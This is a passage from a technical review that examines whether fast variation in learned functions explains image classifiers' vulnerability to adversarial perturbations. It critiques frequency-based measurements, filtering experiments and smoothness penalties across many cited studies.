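Their noise-fitting score is the loss on test pictures with clean labels minus the loss on the same pictures with wavy labels. Suppose a network has not learned the wave and gives the true class a probability of 99% on the picture with $S = 0.5$. Its loss is 0.01 on the clean label and 3.07 on the wavy one, so the score is about −3.06. A network that has learned the wave gives the true class 55% and scores about −1.08. During training, the score typically falls while the network learns the classes, then rises once it starts to fit the wave. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared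 networks by the lowest point of this curve, because the score doesn't fall very far if the network learns the wave quickly.

Six convolutional networks with test accuracies from 89.4% to 95.8% all learned slow waves more readily than fast ones. Over a range of 0 to 0.1 cycles per unit, they fitted the slowest waves almost immediately and did not learn the fastest within 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given wave more easily, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, delayed the learning of fast waves. According to the appendix, three of the six networks failed to fit a wave of frequency 0.04, although the paper's opening figure shows one of the three starting to fit it at about epoch 150.

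A frequency of 0.04 means one oscillation per 25 units, where the pictures have been normalised by subtracting each pixel value's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A normalised CIFAR-10 picture is about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units long, so this is again a very slow wave. It also varies in only one direction at any given picture. Scaling the picture's contrast changes its length and moves it along the wave, while a small step at right angles to that direction leaves the length almost unchanged. The score measures how easily a network learns a slow dependence on overall contrast, and it provides little evidence about the many other directions an attacker can use.

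### Paths between test pictures

The label test requires a new network for every wave. To measure networks that already exist, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended one test picture gradually into another,

$$\mathbf{X}_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{X}_0 + \lambda\,\mathbf{X}_1,$$

and recorded the ten class probabilities at evenly spaced points. They used a step of 1 unit for CIFAR-10 and 7 for ImageNet, which typically gave 50 to 100 points per path. They then computed the discrete Fourier transform of each class's probability along the path, averaged the magnitudes over the classes, and reported the share above 0.05 cycles per step. "High frequency" here therefore means more than one oscillation per 20 points.

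For CIFAR-10 they drew 200 pairs from each class and 200 from each of the 45 combinations of two classes, which makes 2,000 paths within classes and 9,000 between classes. For ImageNet they drew 50 pairs from each of the 1,000 classes and 1,000 pairs from different classes.

On CIFAR-10, the more accurate networks had lower frequencies on paths within a class and higher frequencies on paths between classes. This gap widened with longer training, a better architecture, more training images, more effective data augmentation, or training a second network to imitate the first. A small amount of mixup, which trains on blends of two images, also widened the gap, but strong mixup reduced both the gap and accuracy.

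The results on ImageNet were more mixed. The gap grew during training in all ten networks measured, and the frequencies between classes rose. The frequencies within classes fell in some networks, such as the ResNets, and rose in others, such as the CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention. One of the CoAtNets tied for the highest accuracy of the ten, at 81.7%, so high accuracy doesn't require low frequencies within a class. ResNet-50 had its highest frequencies in the classes whose pictures vary most, but the CoAtNets showed no clear relation between frequency and variation.

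If these measurements are right, high function frequency is not a defect in itself. A classifier has to change its answer somewhere between an image of a cat and an image of a truck. A function that stays flat around both images and changes quickly in between has strong high-frequency components, and its boundary is far from both images. Removing those components would spread the change over a longer distance but might not move the boundary. The explanation under test must therefore include where the fast variation is, as well as its strength.

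### What the paths can hide

Some of the CIFAR-10 result may follow from accuracy alone. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues drew the pairs at random and do not mention leaving out misclassified pictures. If errors are independent, about 20% of the paths within a class have a misclassified picture at one or both ends when accuracy is 89.4%, compared with about 8% when it is 95.8%. The probabilities must change along most of these paths, so a more accurate network would show lower frequencies within classes even if its function were equally smooth around the pictures it classifies correctly.

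The between-class figure has a different problem. A discrete Fourier transform treats the samples as one cycle of a repeating signal. A path from one class to another starts and ends at different values, so the repetition creates a jump that is not in the network. The effect is large. For a path of 80 points, counting the constant term, the share above the threshold comes out as follows:

| Probability of the first class along the path | Share above 0.05 |
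|---|---|
| Falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 | 32% |
| Drops suddenly from 1 to 0 halfway | 30% |
| Drops suddenly from 1 to 0 after a quarter of the path | 34% |
| Falls in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.1 | 27% |

(The second class mirrors the first, and in the last row the other classes share the remaining 10%.) A straight decline scores about the same as a sudden drop, so this number barely depends on how steep the boundary is. It goes up when the network is more confident at the two ends, as accurate networks often are, or when the prediction switches several times on the way. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues interpret the rise between classes as evidence of sharper boundaries, but the paper describes no correction for the jump, and without one the evidence is weak.

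They also measured probabilities instead of scores. Where one class scores far above the others, its probability is close to 1, and a ripple in its score barely changes that probability. A network can therefore look smoother within a class merely because its score gaps have grown.

The step size also matters, because samples capture a wave properly only if its wavelength is at least two steps, which is 2 units on CIFAR-10 and 14 on ImageNet. DeepFool's perturbations for CIFAR-10 were 2.3% to 3.0% of the image's norm, or between one and four steps in normalised units, depending on how the images were scaled. A ripple that reverses over such a distance is mostly long enough to capture. On ImageNet, DeepFool flipped GoogLeNet with a change of 0.19%, which is only a tenth to a quarter of one step. A ripple that caused such a flip would go through several complete cycles between neighbouring samples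 and would appear in them at the wrong frequency. For example, a wave parallel to the path with a wavelength of exactly one step, or 7 units, would look constant.

The larger problem is direction, which a finer step would not solve. A ripple's true frequency can be measured only on a path that follows the direction in which the ripple varies. In 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a path and a random direction is typically about $1/55$, so a ripple 4 units long appears to be about 220 units long. A CIFAR-10 path is around 80 units long and would cross about a third of a cycle, which looks like a slow drift. An attacker can move straight along the ripple's direction. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked their method against known waves, but the fastest of these had 0.05 cycles per unit, or one per 20 units, and the waves varied with the picture's length as a vector. The check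 therefore does not show that the method would find a short ripple in an unrelated direction.

The study did not measure robustness and leaves robust networks to future work. The two opposite trends and their size therefore do not indicate how close an image is to the decision boundary.

Rahaman and colleagues had instead used paths to look for isolated regions of a class. For each CIFAR-10 class, they took 50 training pictures and 50 adversarial examples that a ResNet-20 assigned to that class, and searched for a path between every pair along which the prediction never changed. They found one every time. The paths were on average only 3% longer than a straight line, which they took as a sign of simplicity.

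This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in closed pockets. It counts much less strongly against ripples, because a path that is 3% longer than a straight line can deviate from it by up to 12% of the distance between its ends. For two typical CIFAR-10 images, that deviation is around 9 normalised units, which is larger than most perturbations. The search also bent each path towards high scores for the class, so the paths avoided low-scoring regions that a straight line would have crossed.

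### Why fast variation appears anyway

Spectral bias delays fast variation but does not prevent it. In the MNIST experiments, the training loss kept falling after the dip because the network went on to fit the wave. It therefore matters when training stops, and classifiers usually train until they fit nearly all of their training pictures. Their weights grow as they train, which raises the bound on the slope.

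Steep transitions between classes also produce high frequencies. If two training pictures with different labels are close together, the scores have to change quickly between them to give each picture the large gap between correct and incorrect classes that lowers the loss. Scaling up all the scores also makes them steeper, but it adds new frequencies only to the probabilities.

Networks can also express fast variation easily if the data lie on a folded curve or surface. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on points from a flower-shaped curve in the plane, with waves that oscillated along the curve as the target. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves. A point that travels along the curve passes in and out of the petals, so a function that changes slowly across the plane can change quickly along the curve. If photographs lie on a similarly folded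 surface, the frequency required along the surface may be much higher than the function's frequency in pixel space.

### Fitted label errors

To fit a mislabelled picture surrounded by correctly labelled ones, a network has to change its output abruptly. If the picture has a neighbour at distance $s$ in each of two opposite directions, the score gap must go from positive to negative and back over a distance of $2s$, like one cycle of a wave of length $2s$. The function can stay smooth elsewhere.

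Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that such errors can make a classifier vulnerable however it fits them. Suppose that a collection of $N$ small balls of radius $\rho$ contains a share $c_1$ of all inputs, that each ball contains inputs of one class only, and that each has a share of at least $c_2/N$. Every training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples is at least

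$$m \ge \frac{N}{\eta\, c_2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta},$$

then with probability $1 - \delta$, changes of size $2\rho$ can make any classifier that fits the training set perfectly go wrong on at least a share $c_1$ of inputs.

This holds because, with that many examples, every ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so every input in the ball is within $2\rho$ of a point that the classifier gets wrong. The ordinary test error can still be practically zero, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

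With 50,000 training pictures, as in CIFAR-10, and 1% wrong labels, the theorem applies to at most 63 balls if they contain 90% of the inputs and $\delta$ is 5%. To explain flips caused by changes of L-infinity size 8/255, each ball could contain only pictures whose pixel values differ by at most 8/255. Sixty-three groups of near-duplicates do not make up 90% of all photographs, so the theorem shows how the mechanism works but does not account for the flips seen in practice.

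Sanyal and colleagues also say that classifiers are far more vulnerable than memorised wrong labels alone would make them. They found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but removing them did not make ordinarily trained networks robust. Their networks did become more vulnerable as they added label noise and trained to zero training error. Adversarially trained networks left some of the wrong labels unfitted, along with some correctly labelled but unusual pictures, which lowered their test accuracy somewhat.

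*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives theoretical support for the same mechanism. It shows that even when the true function is robust, a model that fits the noise in its training data can predict well on ordinary inputs while its error under attack becomes very large.

Smoothing helps with label errors only if it stops the network from fitting them. Suppose the network fits a wrong label, and the wrong region around the mislabelled picture has radius $r$. An attacker who can move a picture by up to $\varepsilon$ then succeeds on every picture within $r + \varepsilon$ of the mislabelled one. A sharper spike in the learned function has a smaller $r$, so it exposes fewer pictures to attack. If the smoothed network still fits the wrong label, the spike has to be wider, which reduces both accuracy and robustness.

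Sanyal and colleagues also argue that ordinary training tends to produce boundaries that are too simple. In one of their theorems, the data lie in small discs around the points of a square grid, and the label depends on whether the nearest grid point's coordinates have an even sum. For certain arrangements of the discs, a straight line separates the classes but passes too close to some of the data. A classifier that follows the even-odd rule alternates across the plane like a chessboard and tolerates larger changes to the input. The theorem guarantees only that the straight line's error under attack is at least 0.05%, so it shows that a faster-varying function can be more robust, but not that the difference is large.

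### Starting with high frequencies

A network can also contain fast variation before training begins. Ramasinghe and colleagues sampled a slow wave, $\sin(\pi x)$, at points one unit apart and trained ReLU networks to fit the samples. A network that started with ordinary random weights recovered the slow wave. The researchers trained another network first on $\sin(10\pi x)$, which oscillates ten times as fast, and then on the same samples of the slow wave. Its final output contained both waves.

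The fast wave completes exactly five cycles between neighbouring samples, so it has the same value at every sample. Apart from that constant shift, the training loss therefore did not penalize the wave. Training pictures are also far apart compared with an adversarial perturbation, so the loss may not penalize a ripple that fits between them either. Spectral bias makes training unlikely to add such a ripple, but it does not remove one that is already there.

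Networks with Gaussian units, which respond only to a narrow range of inputs, behaved the same way. They started with high frequencies and ended up with a jagged function under a standard initialisation, but when the initial weights were small enough, they started without high frequencies and recovered the slow wave. Low initial frequencies therefore seem to matter more than the ReLU.

For images, Ramasinghe and colleagues could not train the network on a fast wave in every direction, because a product of thousands of sines is practically zero everywhere. Instead they trained nine kinds of network on randomly shuffled labels, which they expected to add high frequencies, and then trained them again on the correct ones. Each network reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with either starting point, but their test accuracies differed a great deal:

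| Network | Random start | Start from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.69% | 80.86% |
| VGG16 | 88.24% | 71.55% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.18% | 62.72% |
| AlexNet | 80.11% | 51.31% |
| ConvMixer | 86.72% | 49.33% |

The drop fits their explanation, but training on shuffled labels also changes the size of the weights and the patterns the early layers detect, so frequency may not be the only cause. They measured test accuracy and did not attack the networks.

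### A measurement on CLIP models

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) measures CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and are then adapted to particular tasks. The paper compares versions of the same model, smoothed to different degrees by rounding off the corner in its ReLU units. The first measure it tries adds up all the changes in a class score along the path between two pictures and divides the total by the distance between them. On a ResNet-50, this measure barely changed, staying between 0.31 and 0.32 at all five levels of smoothing.

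They then blended only the coarse, medium or fine detail of one picture into another and measured the response to each. With the most smoothing, the ResNet-50's response to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while its response to coarse detail hardly changed, from 3.28 to 3.22. They conclude that simpler functions rely on coarse detail, and argue that using fine detail requires a function that varies rapidly, but the linear checkerboard classifier is a counterexample to that argument. Their blending test measures image frequency, and the path measure stayed flat, so it provides no evidence that function frequency changed as well.

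In tests on CIFAR-10, smoothing made the ResNet-50 less robust to PGD attacks. With an L-infinity limit of 0.03, its accuracy under attack fell from 41.21% without smoothing to 26.59% at the second-highest level of smoothing, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 96.01% to 96.69%. This is the opposite of what the simple explanation predicts, but the attacks may have been too weak to settle the question. The basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, left the unsmoothed network with 88.29% accuracy, compared with 53.90% for a single FGSM step. An attack with many steps should lower accuracy at least as much as one with a single step, so the iterative method evidently fell well short of the worst case, and PGD may have done so too.

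## Experiments that filter coarse and fine detail in images

Chang and colleagues blended coarse and fine detail separately, and many other researchers use filters to separate the two. Their experiments concern image frequency and provide only indirect evidence about function frequency.

The usual filter starts with the image's Fourier transform, which for a 32 by 32 image gives 1,024 numbers per colour channel, one for each wave pattern. Researchers arrange these numbers with the coarsest patterns at the centre and choose a radius. The numbers within that radius give the coarse part of the image, the rest give the fine part, and the two parts add up to the original. They can then show one part to a trained classifier, train a new classifier on it, or confine an adversarial perturbation to it.

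### Fine detail that people cannot read

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 12, which leaves about 43% of the numbers in the coarse part. They show eight test pictures for which a ResNet-18 labelled the original and the fine part correctly but the coarse part wrongly. To a person, the coarse part looks almost identical to the original and the fine part is barely visible. They chose these pictures as illustrations and give no rate for the whole test set, so the examples show that this can happen but not that it is common.

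They derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness from such cases. If removing an image's fine detail changes a correct label, the network cannot be robust on that image to changes as large as the detail removed. This is true, but it only shows that the decision boundary is no farther from the image than the size of the removed detail, and an adversarial perturbation may be much smaller.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on one part of the pictures and tested them on the originals:

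| Radius of the split | Test accuracy after training on the coarse part | Test accuracy after training on the fine part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. They conclude that coarse detail generalises much better, but the test favours coarse detail. A network trained only on fine detail was never trained on the coarse shapes that dominate the original pictures, so it could fail on those pictures even if it had learned something useful.

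Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, avoided this problem by filtering the test pictures as well. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, their networks exceeded 50% accuracy using fine detail that is nearly invisible to people. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' network reached 57% on CIFAR-10 pictures containing only fine detail. Fine detail therefore carries information about the class, and a network that uses it isn't necessarily fitting noise.

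Wang and colleagues also compared training on correct labels with training on randomly shuffled ones. After one epoch with correct labels, a network classified about 40% of the training pictures correctly from the coarsest detail alone (radius 4). With shuffled labels, it hardly learned to use that detail. Ramasinghe and colleagues used shuffled labels to add high function frequencies. If both are right, shuffling labels raises both a network's function frequencies and its use of fine detail, so researchers who measure only one could easily attribute the other's effects to it.

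### Sensitivity maps

Yin and colleagues also measured sensitivity to one pattern at a time. They added a single Fourier wave of fixed norm to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every wave. Plotting each error rate at its wave's frequency gives a map with the coarsest patterns in the middle.

The ordinary network made many errors for all but the coarsest waves. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both greatly reduced the errors for fine waves but increased them for some of the coarsest. With more natural damage to the pictures, both kinds of training similarly helped against noise and many kinds of blur but reduced accuracy under fog or lowered contrast, which mostly change coarse detail. With the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

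The waves in these maps had an L2 length of 4, or about 18 grey levels per pixel value if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is roughly five or six times the length of the perturbations DeepFool found on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues also chose each wave for its frequency, without adapting it to the picture. The maps therefore show how moderately large structured noise affects a network, not how far away the nearest boundary is.

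A linear score, such as the checkerboard classifier's, has no fast waves, and its map would show the Fourier transform of the weights.

### Smoother filters in robust networks

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. If neighbouring weights are similar, the filter averages over fine detail and largely ignores it. Wang and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 looked smoother than those of an ordinary one. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found the same in a ResNet-20. They also measured the ratio of the uniform part of the first layer's output to the rest, which rose from about 1 to 6.36 during adversarial training, but only to 2.03 during ordinary training.

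To test whether smooth filters cause robustness, Wang and colleagues smoothed the filters of finished networks. They replaced each weight $w_{i,j}$ with

$$w_{i,j} + \rho \sum_{(h,k)} w_{h,k},$$

where the sum runs over its eight neighbours and $\rho$ sets the strength. At $\rho = 1$, the ordinary network's accuracy under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, which is still worse than guessing. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the same smoothing lowered accuracy under this attack from 40.3% to 33.7%, although it helped against an attack three times as large (from 3.8% to 13.1%).

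This is a fairly drastic intervention. Wang and colleagues duplicated edge values outside the grid. With this padding and $\rho = 1$, every weight in a 3 by 3 checkerboard filter of $+1$ and $-1$ with $+1$ in the corners becomes $+1$. A filter that detected the finest detail now measures average brightness, while one that already measured brightness becomes nine times stronger. The later layers were not trained on such signals, so the loss of accuracy isn't surprising. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters, but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

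Filtering the pictures instead of the network gives equally modest results. When Huang and colleagues kept only the central 16 by 16 block of frequencies, their adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD rose from 43.1% to 46.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 76.7% to 74.2%. Against the C&W attack (named after Carlini and Wagner), even the lightest filter raised accuracy from 39.8% to 61.1%, probably because this attack stops changing the picture once the label flips, leaving it just past the boundary, where almost any further change can move it back across.

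A jump like that would probably disappear if the attacker knew about the filter, because the filter and the network together form one classifier, and an attacker can compute the gradient through both.

### Perturbations that rely on coarse detail

If flips depended on fine detail, an attack confined to coarse detail should be much weaker. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, using ImageNet pictures and leading defences from a 2017 competition. Restricting a perturbation's frequencies improved the attack only when the low frequencies were kept. The adversarially trained defences were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks were. The perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16/255, so the results count against the defences but are weaker evidence about changes that nobody would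 notice.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* reports large differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on pictures from ImageNet, and concludes that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations also depend on the dataset. Consistent with this, when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the coarse and fine patterns in the training pictures, the distances to the boundary largely swapped too.

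Architecture seems to matter as well. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* compares convolutional networks with transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The paper removes all detail finer than a cutoff from finished adversarial images, then raises the cutoff step by step to let finer detail back in. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40% as detail returned, then fell to zero as the finer parts of the perturbation came back. With only coarse detail present, convolutional networks had nearly the same accuracy on adversarial and ordinary images, while transformers' accuracy on the two differed by 10 to 20 percentage points. Transformers' accuracy on adversarial images also began to fall at a lower cutoff.

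A second experiment swapped frequency bands between each picture and its adversarial version. The medium and fine parts of the perturbation caused most of the errors in an ordinary ResNet-18, while the coarse and medium parts caused most of them in an adversarially trained one.

Both experiments analyze perturbations that the attack had already chosen. They can show which frequency band of a perturbation does the damage, but another perturbation confined to a different band might work just as well. The 40% peak also understates how much the filter removed, because ordinary networks do badly on blurred images even without an attack.

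Studies seem to disagree about where the perturbations against adversarially trained networks lie. Huang and colleagues put them mainly in the low frequencies, while *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* shows that perturbed images differ most from ordinary ones in the high frequencies. Much of this disagreement may come from the scale of the second comparison, which uses the logarithm of a ratio, because photographs contain little high-frequency detail. Suppose a picture has amplitude 100 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one, and the perturbation adds 2 to the first and 1 to the second. The low-frequency change is twice as large, but it raises the amplitude by only 2%, while the high-frequency change raises it by 100%. A mostly low-frequency perturbation can therefore look mostly high-frequency on this scale.

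### Attacks restricted to one band

An attack that searches within a single band is a better test of that band than filtering a finished perturbation. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran such attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers written questions about pictures. They used PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on 400 multiple-choice questions, and report two rates:

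| Frequencies available to the attack | Attack success rate | Prediction flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

A flip is any change of answer, including from wrong to right. The success rate must mean something else, and the model's ordinary accuracy of 61.7% narrows the options. The success rate can't be the share of all answers that went from right to wrong, because only 61.7% were right to start with. Nor does it fit the share of initially right answers that changed. If 81.25% of those changed, and every initially wrong answer changed too, the flip rate would be at most 88%. The numbers do fit the share of answers that were wrong after the attack, since some flips would have landed on the right option. On that reading the figure to compare with 81% is not zero but 38%, the error rate without any attack. (All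 of this assumes that the 400 questions were about as hard as the rest.)

Attacks work in either band. At 8/255, however, nearly every answer changes in all three cases, so the experiment could not have detected a difference in how vulnerable the classifier is to attacks in each band.

The same study's test with random noise is harder to accept. Gaussian noise at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255 flipped about half the model's answers in every case, whether the noise was limited to low frequencies, limited to high frequencies or unfiltered. In a smaller test on different pictures, Gaussian noise flipped only 2.9% of the same model's answers. The noise strengths in the two tests may have differed, but a flip rate near 50% for such faint noise suggests that something else was also changing the answers. Repeating the procedure with the noise set to zero would show whether this was the case.

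Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that a low-frequency attack on CLIP needed a size limit of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. They also found that the gradient of CLIP's loss extends well into the medium and high image frequencies, and that removing those frequencies changed CLIP's internal representations of adversarial images much more than those of ordinary or noisy images.

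Some of the eightfold difference may come from the sizes of the bands. In a related measurement, Nie and colleagues describe radii from 0 to 30 as low. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that circle contains only about 5.6% of the frequencies. If a linear score responded equally to every frequency, its gradient within the circle would have $\sqrt{0.056} \approx 0.24$ times its full length, and the L2 distance to the boundary would be about 4.2 times as long. The attack would be weaker merely because it had fewer patterns to combine. (The measured factor of eight is in L-infinity, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

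This would also help reconcile the result with that of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who found that an ImageNet network was harder to flip along high frequencies. They compared blocks with equal numbers of frequencies. A network can respond more strongly to each coarse pattern and still be easier to attack through fine detail, because there are many more fine patterns.

### Separating frequency reliance from robustness

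Robust networks often rely less on fine detail, but this correlation does not establish whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*.

The researchers began with networks that earlier work had made more robust through neural guidance. This method trains a network both to classify pictures and to make its last internal layer resemble recordings of human brain activity. Each of seven ResNet-18s was guided by recordings from a different visual region, from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the temporal-occipital area (TO). The four controls were a network with no guidance, one guided by random signals, and two guided by real V1 or TO recordings paired with the wrong pictures. Guidance from later regions produced more robust networks.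 The controls did not show these gains, so the benefit depended on the content of the recordings.

Shao and colleagues then attacked each network with PGD and measured how the power of the successful perturbations was divided among bands of image frequency. They treated a band's share as the network's reliance on it. Across the ten networks other than the unguided one, they compared the change in each share with the gain in robustness:

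| Cycles across the picture | Rank correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The band from 28 to 56 cycles is the "human channel", a range that earlier work had identified as critical for human object recognition. The correlation of 0.98 supports this channel less strongly than it appears to, because the four correlations are not independent evidence. The shares always add up to 100%, so a network that relies less on one band must appear to rely more on others.

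Shao and colleagues also trained new networks to rely on chosen frequency bands, without using any brain recordings. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions in which only the chosen band was intact. Outside that band, they kept the strength of every wave pattern but shifted each pattern by a random amount, which destroys shapes without blurring the picture. They trained five networks for each condition and attacked them with perturbations of seven sizes, from 1/255 to 7/255.

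Networks trained to rely on the human channel became less robust than the unguided ones, and the stronger bias reduced robustness more. Training on both the human channel and the coarsest detail also reduced robustness. The results section reports slight improvements from a bias towards coarse detail alone, but the methods section describes every biased network as comparable to the baseline or worse. The networks biased towards coarse detail alone had shifted towards it much more than the guided ones had. If that shift made the guided networks robust, the larger shift should have helped more.

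The printed formula weakens the result for the human channel because it centres the intact band at $2^{4.5} \approx 23$ cycles across the picture, with half its peak strength at 16 and 32. Most of the 28 to 56 range falls outside those limits. Shao and colleagues report that reliance did rise in the targeted range, so the formula may contain a misprint. If it is correct, the experiment mostly tested the neighbouring band. The result for coarse detail does not depend on this formula.

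Changing the training images is only one way to change what a network relies on. Another is to add a fixed blurring layer at the front of the network. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work in which such a layer improved robustness, but point out that it also alters the gradients that an attacker uses, so the apparent gain could be partly a failure of the attack.

### Fine detail, gradient length and distance

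To supplement a theorem about steepness in his or her thesis, Luo filtered CIFAR-10 images at ten cutoffs and found that gradient norms rose as the images included more fine detail. This agrees with the view that fine detail makes a network steeper, but the experiment used one small network and did not test any attacks. A larger gradient norm brings the decision boundary closer only if the gap between class scores does not grow along with it.

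Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave each picture a score that combines its distance to the decision boundary with its dependence on fine detail. They estimate the L2 distance to the boundary with an attack. To measure dependence on fine detail, they remove the finest detail, then the next finest, and so on until the predicted label changes, which gives what they call the flipping frequency. A picture whose label changes early depends on fine detail. They rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 before combining them.

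They argue that distance alone is inadequate because pictures at similar distances needed different numbers of attack steps. But the number of steps measures how hard the search was, and an attacker can usually run more steps. A better reason to add a second measurement is that attacks give only upper limits on the distance. The second measurement might reveal some of the pictures that an attack wrongly made look safe.

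In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the class that was easiest to attack depended less on the coarsest detail. To give the same label as for the whole picture, the network needed the bands from the finest (number 32) down to about number 9. For the class that was hardest to attack, it needed them down to about number 1:

| CIFAR-10 class | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under PGD | Coarsest band needed, on average |
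|---|---|---|---|
| Least vulnerable | 92.5% | 64.8% | 1.06 |
| Most vulnerable | 48.3% | 16.4% | 9.44 |

However, the two ingredients overlap, because removing detail flips the label sooner when the score gap is small. Suppose removing the finest band lowers the gap by 0.2 in two pictures. The label flips if the gap was 0.1 but not if it was 1, even though the network responds equally to the band in both pictures. The vulnerable class has only 48.3% accuracy, so many of its pictures probably have small gaps and would flip early for that reason. Nayak and colleagues report that the combined score identifies likely mistakes more precisely than either ingredient alone. The score is therefore useful as a warning, but this result does not show that reliance on fine detail causes the mistakes.

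### What filtering can reveal about function frequency

A filter compares the score at two points, the picture with some detail and the picture without it. Two points cannot distinguish a slope from a wave. Let $s$ be the strength of a fine pattern, with $s = 0.1$ in the original picture and $s = 0$ after filtering, and consider two score gaps for the original class:

$$g_1(s) = 10s - 0.5, \qquad g_2(s) = -0.5\cos(10\pi s).$$

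Both gaps equal 0.5 for the original picture and −0.5 for the filtered one, so filtering flips both labels. Strengthening the pattern to $s = 0.2$ separates them, because the first gap rises to 1.5 while the second returns to −0.5. Sharpening a picture in small steps would therefore reveal more about oscillation than removing its detail once. Wani and colleagues instead removed detail gradually, over many steps. In two sample pictures, the gap between the model's top class and the runner-up shrank smoothly well before the label changed. This looks more like a slope than a strong oscillation, but the evidence comes from only two pictures, and removing detail follows only one path through image space.

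Filters do have an exact effect on function frequency, although not the one the shared word suggests. Each wave in the score has the form $\sin(2\pi\,\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \varphi)$, where $\mathbf{k}$ has one entry per pixel value and can therefore be viewed as a picture. If a blur $B$ comes before the network, the wave becomes

$$\sin(2\pi\,\mathbf{k}\cdot B\mathbf{x} + \varphi) = \sin(2\pi\,(B^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{k})\cdot\mathbf{x} + \varphi).$$

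For a symmetric blur, $B^{\mathsf T} = B$, so the blur acts on a ripple's frequency vector $\mathbf{k}$ as it acts on a photograph. If the blur weakens a checkerboard to a tenth of its strength, a ripple that oscillated 10 times per unit along the checkerboard direction now oscillates once per unit with the same amplitude, and an attacker has to move ten times as far to get from a crest to a trough. A ripple that oscillates just as fast as overall brightness changes is unaffected by the blur.

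Blurring therefore slows some fast waves and leaves others unchanged, depending on the pattern along which they vary. It also flattens the linear checkerboard score, which contains no fast waves, so a gain in robustness after blurring does not by itself show that the blur slowed one.

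## Experiments with training that promotes smoothness

Blurring an image limits which patterns reach the network. Training can instead limit how fast the output changes with the input, whatever pattern the input change follows. Some methods do this by adding a penalty to the training loss, and others by altering the training images.

### Penalties on the input gradient

The oldest such penalty is double backpropagation, which Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, credit to Drucker and Le Cun (1992). If $\ell(\mathbf{x})$ is the usual loss on a training picture, training minimises the average of

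$$\ell(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,\ell(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The name refers to the second round of differentiation that training needs, because it has to find out how each weight affects the length of a gradient. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids this cost by estimating the slope from the loss at two nearby points, which takes two ordinary passes. DataGrad, an earlier method described in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), similarly penalises the change in loss between a picture and its adversarial version.

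Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on pictures of letters (notMNIST). They attacked each network with FGSM, then tested the altered pictures on all the others. Networks trained with the gradient penalty held up well against pictures made to fool other networks. They generally did better than networks trained on FGSM examples when the perturbations exceeded the 0.3 used in that training. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients, and the resulting pictures also fooled every other network.

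A network that resists another network's adversarial examples has different weak directions from that network, but its decision boundary may still be close to the inputs. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) found that a gradient penalty helps but is not enough without adversarial training. Ross and Doshi-Velez also got their best results on SVHN by combining the two.

### What the penalties charge each wave

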